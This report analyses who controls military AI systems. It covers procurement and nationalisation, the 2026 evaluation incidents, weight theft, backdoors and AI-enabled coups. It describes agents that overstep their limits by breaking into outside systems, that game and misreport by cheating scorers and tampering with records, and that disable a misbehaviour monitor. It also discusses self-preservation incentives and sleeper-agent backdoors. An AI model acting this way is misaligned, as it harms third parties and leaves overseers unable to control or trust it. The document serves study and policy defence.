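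| Who can switch it off? | The company, the cloud owner and the government | The government | The government |
| Who understands it best? | The company | The company, though government testers can learn a lot | Project staff, if the best engineers join |
| Who answers to voters? | Officials, for how they use it | Officials, for its use and operation | Officials, for everything, though secrecy may hide much of it |

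Buying access costs least at first and gives the government each new model as soon as it is ready, but it is also the easiest arrangement for a company to interrupt. Officials remain answerable for how they use the system, but when it goes wrong they can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the government's data.

Running the model's weights on government hardware greatly improves positive control, the assurance that the system will work when lawfully ordered to, because a supplier that changes its mind can't turn off a model it has already delivered. But it also removes a domestic check, since the company can no longer notice or stop an unlawful use. A government that wanted both positive control and a domestic check could give the power to inspect and suspend the system to someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge or a congressional inspector, rather than the company.

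A state project would remove the company from the decision, but the people who command the system would still not be the people who understand it. A minister could order a government engineer to explain a model, but would be no better able than before to tell whether the explanation was right. Engineers could also resign from a state laboratory, and the government would have no second supplier to turn to.

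If a military mainly needs finished models, running several companies' models on its own clusters seems to give it most of the control that a state project would, at much lower cost. The case for a state project is stronger if frontier models turn out to be decisive weapons, or if the companies jointly refuse to cooperate.

### Nationalisation and the Manhattan Project

People who favour nationalisation compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. No democracy lets a private board own nuclear weapons and decide when the state may use them. If AI became as powerful, the same principle would seem to apply, however responsible the board was. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with aircraft makers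 more than outright seizure.

The events of 2026 gave this view new support. The government found that it depended on a company it had declared a security risk, and the companies' agents were accidentally reaching government websites. State ownership would put one authority in charge of developing and using the system. It could also end the commercial pressure to release models early, though a race with a foreign rival could create the same pressure.

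Toh and Mullins argued in October for part of this programme. They recall that government planners dictated the terms of weapons production in the Second World War, and that from the late 1970s the state gave up much of its ability to build and maintain technology. They want the state to rebuild that ability, especially for the data that military AI uses, while still buying commercial technology. They accept that this will be less efficient at first. The administration was moving in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

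Taking over the companies would be expensive and legally difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes. At Colossus 2's price per gigawatt, the five largest data centres alone would cost about $167 billion, more than five times the AI Arsenal request, not including the firms that make the models.

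The Manhattan Project is a misleading model for such a takeover. In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry, so the government created one and was its only customer. AI companies already have a huge civilian market, and their sales fund much of their research. A state project would have to replace that revenue with taxes or keep selling AI products to the public. The bomb project also had a fixed goal, whereas a state laboratory that caught up with today's best model would have to start on the next one immediately. Many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, and some would probably fail to get security clearances or prefer to work elsewhere.

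The US government relied on contractors to build the atomic bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, while the government owned the sites and the product. This arrangement is closer to running company models on government clusters than to a project the state carries out alone.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more useful on the question of who decides. In July 1945 about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. He never saw it. The people who knew the weapon best could not veto its use, and the Pentagon now wants its suppliers to have no veto either. This lack of a veto is also why critics of a state project worry about concentrated power.

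### How different is China?

A Chinese AI company could hardly have fought a case like Anthropic's in court. Besides its legal powers over private firms, Beijing can gain influence through small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Regulators can also stop a company's plans without a trial, as they did in November 2020, when they halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

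The state's hold on these companies is incomplete, because it also needs them to succeed. Founders and engineers can leave. The company behind the AI agent Manus, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A party committee can order a laboratory to serve the army, but it cannot tell from a model's weights whether the laboratory has done its best work.

For finished models the PLA has less need of that hold, because it can use DeepSeek's published weights, though so can any other army.

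## Could the system act against its operators' orders?

A model may not do what a government wants, even if it runs on the government's own hardware and the supplier cannot switch it off. An agent can pursue an authorised task by unauthorised means. For instance, a logistics agent told to get fuel to a base might break into an ally's ordering system to move the base up the queue. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". A system can also pursue aims its developers never intended. If they trained a planning model to win officers' approval, it might learn to make plans look good and leave out their weaknesses. Governments can lose control of even an obedient system if the people who approve its plans can no longer judge them.

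Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel used the phrase "loss of control" for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The phrase therefore covers both an agent that leaves its test environment for a few hours and a machine that takes over a country.

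### The incidents of summer 2026

Three organisations have published first-hand accounts of agents that exceeded their authority: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the *Incident Report* (2026) of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. In each case, testers were measuring how well agents could break into computer systems and had turned off filters that normally block such work.

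| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company | 6 of 141,006 test runs broke into the systems of three organisations | 10 of 122 test runs included 19 unauthorised actions |
| Who noticed | The victim first, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, in a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security team, from unusual network traffic |
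| How it ended | The victim cut off access, and OpenAI later stopped the tests | Anthropic found the runs afterwards and halted its cyber tests | AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert |
| What changed | Stronger isolation and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Software that blocks escape attempts, and clearer limits in the instructions | Live monitoring, and internet access only where testers can justify it |

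Each of OpenAI's agents was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The numbers in the table come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board.

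The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. Agents on the message board soon got the answers by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI's scoring software would check how they had done it. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

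Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One waited until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. This should worry a military, because negative control depends on a system correctly identifying who may give it orders. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In a summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that when they tampered with records they were trying to fool the scorer.

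The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut them off. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet and use a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

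On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of the cases. No court has tested these figures. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces the same risks.

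Anthropic's agents could reach the internet more easily, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left access open. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It identified the company's system as real in all four, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, before an automated check removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's system, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the agents' activity.

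AISI had given its agents internet access to see what they could do with it. Ten runs went wrong, nine of them among the 43 that used Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

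One in 12 runs went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 at Anthropic. The two organisations searched for different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that agents have no fixed rate of disobedience. The rate probably depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and, above all, what the agent can access.

### How much was misconfiguration to blame?

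In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's aims and its developers' intentions. It had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security and two alignment failures. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

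The later judgement fits the evidence better. An open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising what it had reached. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and had to exploit unknown software flaws. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds when the instructions were sound.

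However, the results depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI also stresses that its test conditions differed from public use of these models. Military cyber work may be closer to the tests, because a command that wants an agent to attack an enemy network has to turn off the filters against hacking, connect the agent to real systems, and give it tasks that may prove impossible.

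None of the three accounts shows a system turning against whoever commissioned it. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's own cluster came closest. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tasks. However, that takeover happened largely after 13 July, outside the period that Wijk and colleagues were allowed to examine. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, concluded that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

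Some later reports describe agents interfering with oversight. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) describes agents turning off a monitor meant to detect misbehavior. An agent that disables a monitor is more dangerous than one that only leaves its test environment, because operators rely on the monitor to know when to step in. But it may have done so only because the monitor was in the way of its task.

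### The argument that people could lose control

People who fear something worse than overreach rely on four premises: training does not guarantee that a system has the aims its makers intended; tests may not reveal when its aims differ; a capable system has reasons to avoid being stopped, whatever its aims; and people who depend on the system will hesitate to stop it.

Developers train agents partly by setting them exercises and rewarding success, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. If cheating earns the same reward as solving the problem, training makes cheating more likely too. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic tested the effect by training a model on 80 exercises known to allow cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked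 other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons.

The same experiment is also the best evidence against pessimism about training. The model behaved much better before it went through the flawed exercises, and Anthropic's public models also behaved much better in the same simulations, so developers may be able to prevent much of the trouble by repairing the exercises. That is slow work. In spring 2026 Anthropic had to pull more than a tenth of its exercises for repair, and its reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. A repair can also have side effects. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

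Tests could miss such faults because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, after reviewing Anthropic's own assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did. It noted early on that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A planning model that has been through thousands of exercises could likewise mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

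However, testers can read the reasoning that models write down as they work, and OpenAI's agents mostly made no effort to hide theirs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is weaker evidence about the next one. Monitoring the reasoning also works only while models write it honestly. Anthropic found that some of its training had accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which it fears could teach them to conceal what they are doing. Faults that someone planted deliberately would be even harder to find.

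The premise about being stopped is the most theoretical. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so almost any aim gives it a reason to keep running and to gather access and resources that might help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks how people could keep power over machines "far more powerful than ourselves". OpenAI's agents did collect passwords and access that they had no immediate use for. But some of them also deliberately ended their own runs, giving up their chance of success, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. This looks like devotion to a shared project rather than a drive to survive, though such devotion could also lead a system to resist its operators.

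A system that has a reason to avoid being stopped may not try to. Developers can train a model to accept interruption and can give it only short tasks. None of the three first-hand accounts describes an agent that prevented its operators from ending a run. The threat would also be smaller if AI never exceeds human ability by a huge margin. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, name the philosopher David Thorstad among the most able critics of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to that point. If he is right, people will have more chances to notice a fault and correct it.

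Stopping an AI system can disrupt the work that depends on it. The Pentagon struggled to remove Claude from critical systems even after the president had ordered it to. California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most advanced models, announced in September, lasted only five days. But AISI shut down all its runs at once, Anthropic froze its cyber tests, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run. Organisations can bear the disruption if they have another way to do the work. Stopping is harder in a war, because the enemy will not stop too.

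The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 41 per cent for the whole, while someone who gives each 50 per cent arrives at 6 per cent. Fairly modest disagreements about each premise can therefore produce very different levels of alarm. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour and some evidence for the worry about testing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a system would resist being stopped.

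### The model that OpenAI held back

Testing sometimes catches a problem before a model is released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

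Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for reporting its work. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes her as saying that the bar is extremely high for models that OpenAI ships to users. A government at war might still ask for a model that failed to meet that bar if the model planned or hacked better than the released one. The government would then be relying on a system whose developer doubted the system's reports.

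Nobody has published a reliable probability of a serious loss of control. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that current models make such incidents possible. AISI thinks the trend needs immediate attention, but cannot say how likely the behaviour is outside tests, or how far its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Both organisations have an interest in how the incidents are presented, because OpenAI faces a lawsuit and AISI exists to find such dangers. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is letting four outside groups, including METR, study its internal models and training data. At least one group, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

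### When approval becomes a formality

People can also lose control of a system that never disobeys, by approving whatever it proposes. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias". In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

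In a larger experiment, reported in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study AI and international security, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with somewhat more experience relied on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken one short course on AI might therefore be more likely to rely on it too heavily than one who has taken none. But neither experiment tested trained staff using language models in a war.

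People sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss a machine that is right. Anthropic's reviewers did so when they approved flawed training exercises. California's lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that staff assumed the activity was part of the test. Officers therefore need time and independent information to work out when the machine is wrong, because telling them to be more sceptical would not be enough.

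Officers have little time to check plans during a war. Suppose software sends an officer 30 plans, 3 of which have a serious flaw, and she has 120 minutes to review them. A proper check takes 40 minutes per plan and finds 90 per cent of flaws, while a quick look takes 4 minutes and finds 20 per cent.

| What the officer does | Plans approved | Flawed plans approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Looks quickly at all 30 and rejects those with a flaw she finds | 29.4 | 2.4 |
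| Checks 3 properly and approves the other 27 on trust | 29.7 | 2.7 |
| Checks 3 properly and approves no others | 2.7 | 0.03 |

She signs every approved plan in all three cases, but her signature means much only in the last. In that case 27 plans have to wait, which no commander under attack will readily accept. Instead of picking three at random, she would do better to review the plans that would be hardest to undo, such as a strike near a city, and let software handle changes to a supply schedule. But if the same model writes the summaries she uses to choose, its mistakes will affect her choice too.

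Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and warn that leaders may come to depend on advice whose limits they do not recognise. Something similar happened with a much simpler machine during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry noted that the battery's crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

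Secrecy removes another safeguard, scrutiny by outsiders. Outsiders, including Hugging Face's staff and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code, caught much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. On a classified network, few people may have clearance to see both a model's plan and the intelligence behind it, and a headquarters that finds an error may not be allowed to tell another headquarters that uses the same model.

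### The military's own rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

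Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon should keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it should break off or get instructions. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

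These rules would apply to very little of what a planning cluster does. The directive covers weapons, and a system that only recommends targets is not one. If an officer selects the target from the system's list, the missile that hits it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if she spent only four minutes on the decision. The directive also excludes cyber tools, which agents were using in all three of the summer's cases.

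The Pentagon has said it wants to revise the directive. Cutting reviews would get weapons to the forces sooner, but it would remove one of the few points at which someone outside the programme has to ask how a system might fail. A revision could instead extend the reviews to planning systems and cyber agents, and specify how much time and information an officer needs before an approval counts as human judgement.

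Congress ordered the Pentagon, in the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study AI more capable than any that exists today, up to and including AGI. It will examine where the technology is going and what rivals might do with it, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern it, including how people could override it. Its report is due by the end of January 2027, at about the same time as the Super Intelligence Force's.

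The committee can advise, but the act gives it no power to block a system. The committee's most useful proposal might be a modest requirement that a headquarters finish one exercise a year with its planning system switched off halfway through. Commanders would then learn whether they could still manage without it.

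## Could a foreign power or a domestic faction take it over?

Even a system that always obeys its operators can end up serving the wrong people. A foreign state could steal a copy or tamper with the original, and a domestic faction could seize control of the channels used to give it orders. Outside estimates suggest that no leading AI developer could stop a determined state from stealing its weights, and nobody can reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model. No faction is known to have seized a state with the help of AI, so assessments of that danger must rely on argument and the history of coups.

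### What a thief gets

A model's weights contain most of what its developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would avoid that cost. He would still need chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which he might work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million-token draft of a campaign plan would cost under $5. The thief's copy would also run without the owner's filters and monitoring.

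Someone who stole the model would not get the owner's cluster. A state with few chips could run only a few copies, and the stolen model would fall behind as the owner trained new ones. But a model running on about 24 chips can write a hundred long drafts in a night, so even a small state could make good use of a stolen planning model.

If someone stole a copy of a military's AI model, the military would lose more than exclusive use of it. The thief could describe the military's situation to the copy and see what it recommended, or search for false reports that reliably misled it. The military might never find out, because the original would still be in place.

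The size of frontier model weights gives some protection against theft. They fill terabytes, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte per second, sending that terabyte takes almost 12 days, which gives the staff time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and it does not protect the ideas behind the model. A later RAND report finds these ideas far harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rival who stole only the ideas would still have to pay for training.

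### How secure are the developers?

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each is meant to stop. The last column gives the rough scale of the operation, excluding any tools and access a state already has from earlier operations.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 person, weeks, $10,000 |
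| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain the weights, from password cracking to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of these are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. The experts disagreed most about what states can do, and many said that most of the advanced attacks by states never become public. They largely agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

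The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level two and moving towards level three. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level three. Neither estimate comes from a published audit, but both place developers well below level five. When Anthropic adopted a stricter standard in 2025, it did not claim to be safe from state programmes that specifically targeted it.

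Harris and Harris (2025), two brothers who run the security firm Gladstone AI, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former state hackers. Most of them are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the claim. The public cases they cite support a weaker claim. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

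Moving the weights to a government site would not necessarily keep them safe. Nobody appears to have published a rating of government AI sites on RAND's scale, but RAND lists American intelligence agencies and nuclear power plants among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The Pentagon's planned SCIFs would make it harder to enter or eavesdrop, but level five also requires protection against insiders and compromised suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Harris and Harris point out that American data centres use key parts from China, some of which could be altered for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

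The task force is writing a standard for level five. It has started with buildings, hardware and other things that take years to obtain, so that developers could reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The defences required may change in the meantime. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the original RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach level five and warns that AI will make weaker attackers more capable. An operation that needs a hundred people today might then need ten.

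Protecting a cluster against theft can make it easier to destroy. Spreading it over several sites helps it survive a missile strike, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between the sites would be too vulnerable, even on private fibre-optic lines.

### Tampering and hidden loyalties

A rival might prefer to change how the model behaves rather than steal it. A model with a "backdoor" works normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then does what the attacker intended. A planning model could pass every exercise and still give bad advice in one particular war. The attacker could insert the backdoor through the model's training text, the hardware and software around it, or an employee involved in its training.

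An attacker may need to control very little of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

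The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. A subtler backdoor, such as one that biases military advice, could be much harder to plant.

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor once it is in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

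Finding a trigger by trial and error is close to hopeless. If the trigger is four particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. A cluster that tried a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

Inspectors do better when they can look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Anthropic's researchers have also found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could show almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, though they cautioned that this might work only because of how they had planted the behaviour. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks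 for backdoors in models whose weights the inspector holds. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, which would not be the case for a model that quietly favours one general.

In all these studies the researchers had planted the fault themselves. An intelligence service could test its backdoor against every published method before using it, so the results probably overstate inspectors' chances of finding it. They still suggest that a government should ask for more than paid access to a company's service, which would leave it in the position of the fourth team. Holding the weights helps, but its inspectors would also want the training data, which a company may be reluctant to hand over.

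### Seizure from within

The same weakness could help a domestic faction. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and that coup also collapsed.

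*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a long-standing check on rulers, who have always needed many people to fight, keep records, collect taxes and watch opponents. Those people can refuse, but a small group with obedient machines could manage without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI that is personally loyal to them. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that the army and civil service later adopt. Or a few people could have sole use of the best AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. The danger from secret loyalties could grow over time, because AI models now help build their successors and might pass the loyalties on.

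The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. If a coup needs 100 people and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 per cent. If it needs only five, the chance is 77 per cent. Real coups succeed far more often than the first figure suggests, because soldiers watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Human refusal is therefore already an unreliable check, but plotters who needed fewer people would also have fewer chances of being betrayed.

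There is good reason to doubt that a coup by machines is near. A computing cluster used for military planning cannot occupy a television station, armies still consist mainly of people, and the most alarming scenarios assume AI far beyond today's and large numbers of machines that can fight. These limits offer less protection against smaller abuses, because plotters would need to replace only the people likely to refuse. Harris and Harris worry that one person at a console could launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else approving it or even knowing.

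Opponents of a takeover could also use AI. If courts, legislators, newspapers and rival agencies have systems about as good as the plotters', they can detect the plot and organise against it. Davidson and colleagues largely accept this, which is why exclusive access is one of the three dangers they identify. The objection therefore holds for a country with several strong AI developers but is weak for one that has put its best model in a single secret project.

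The plotters would also have to trust their own AI system. An online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for a misaligned system to seize it instead, because they must rely on the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes the likely result worse if the plotter is reckless.

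Established democracies seldom suffer coups. More often, their leaders have weakened courts, elections and the press step by step, using powers that looked legal. AI may help more with this gradual weakening than with a sudden seizure of power. An official told to draw up a list of journalists to investigate can resign or talk to a newspaper. If a model in a closed data centre does the job instead, that safeguard is lost unless its makers trained it to refuse or someone outside can read its records.

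### The right to command and the passwords

A system can pass the tests for both positive and negative control even if a usurper commands it. If a faction holds the passwords, the system may carry out every order the faction gives (positive control) and do nothing without one (negative control).

A government has lawful control when the power to command the system belongs to an office, and a person who leaves that office loses it. A practical test is what would happen the day after a president lost an election or a court forbade an operation. If the old passwords still worked and nobody outside the chain of command could cancel them, obedience to the law would depend on the good faith of whoever had them. Harris and Harris suggest that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody had intended the post to carry it.

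The domestic threat may also come from the government's own security services. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes foreign thieves, and that model weights are much harder to protect where intelligence agencies use state power at home. Such an agency might have a court order, a key to the building and staff on the project.

### Safeguards for a state project

The threat is greatest if one state project has the best model, so several people have proposed safeguards for that case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the most detailed plan. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a new one internally. Irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. One template for the board is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, which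 has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party.

The board would judge only whether a model is technically safe to train or use. It would have no say over what the government does with the model, so it could stop a dangerous training run but not an unlawful surveillance campaign that uses a technically safe model. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan largely leaves out the concentration of power, though she says that a project should prepare for an attempted coup by its own members and might need an emergency shutdown or military intervention to stop one.

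Harris and Harris ask how many people should independently approve a major decision. The answer depends on which failure a government fears more. Suppose five officials each hold a key, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal and a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach in a crisis.

| Keys needed | Disloyal officials can use the system | Loyal officials can't use it because too few are in reach |
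|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost never | 41% |

Requiring two or three keys greatly reduces the risk of misuse and does little to hinder the response to a crisis. The figures hold only if the officials are independent. If one president appointed all five for their loyalty to him, five keys would give little more protection than one. The appointment rules may matter more than the number of keys, which is a reason to have the legislature or the courts choose some of the holders.

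Separating access also makes a takeover harder. If the engineers who can alter the weights can't give operational orders, and the officers who give orders can't alter the weights or delete the records, a faction needs people in both groups to take control. Harris and Harris add that when a model becomes persuasive enough, nobody should be allowed to question it alone.

Records help only if somebody independent reads them. Davidson and colleagues want projects to log how people use their systems and let outside overseers inspect the logs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with power to demand documents and take complaints from staff. The Pentagon's current inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, which is far too slow for a coup, so the logs would also need live alerts. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence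 to the president, as a model for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

Her plan would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from progressively more senior people, up to the board. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks that requiring approval after about an hour would limit the damage. A one-hour halt is tolerable for a training run but could be disastrous for a system directing air defence, so the same rule could not safely cover both.

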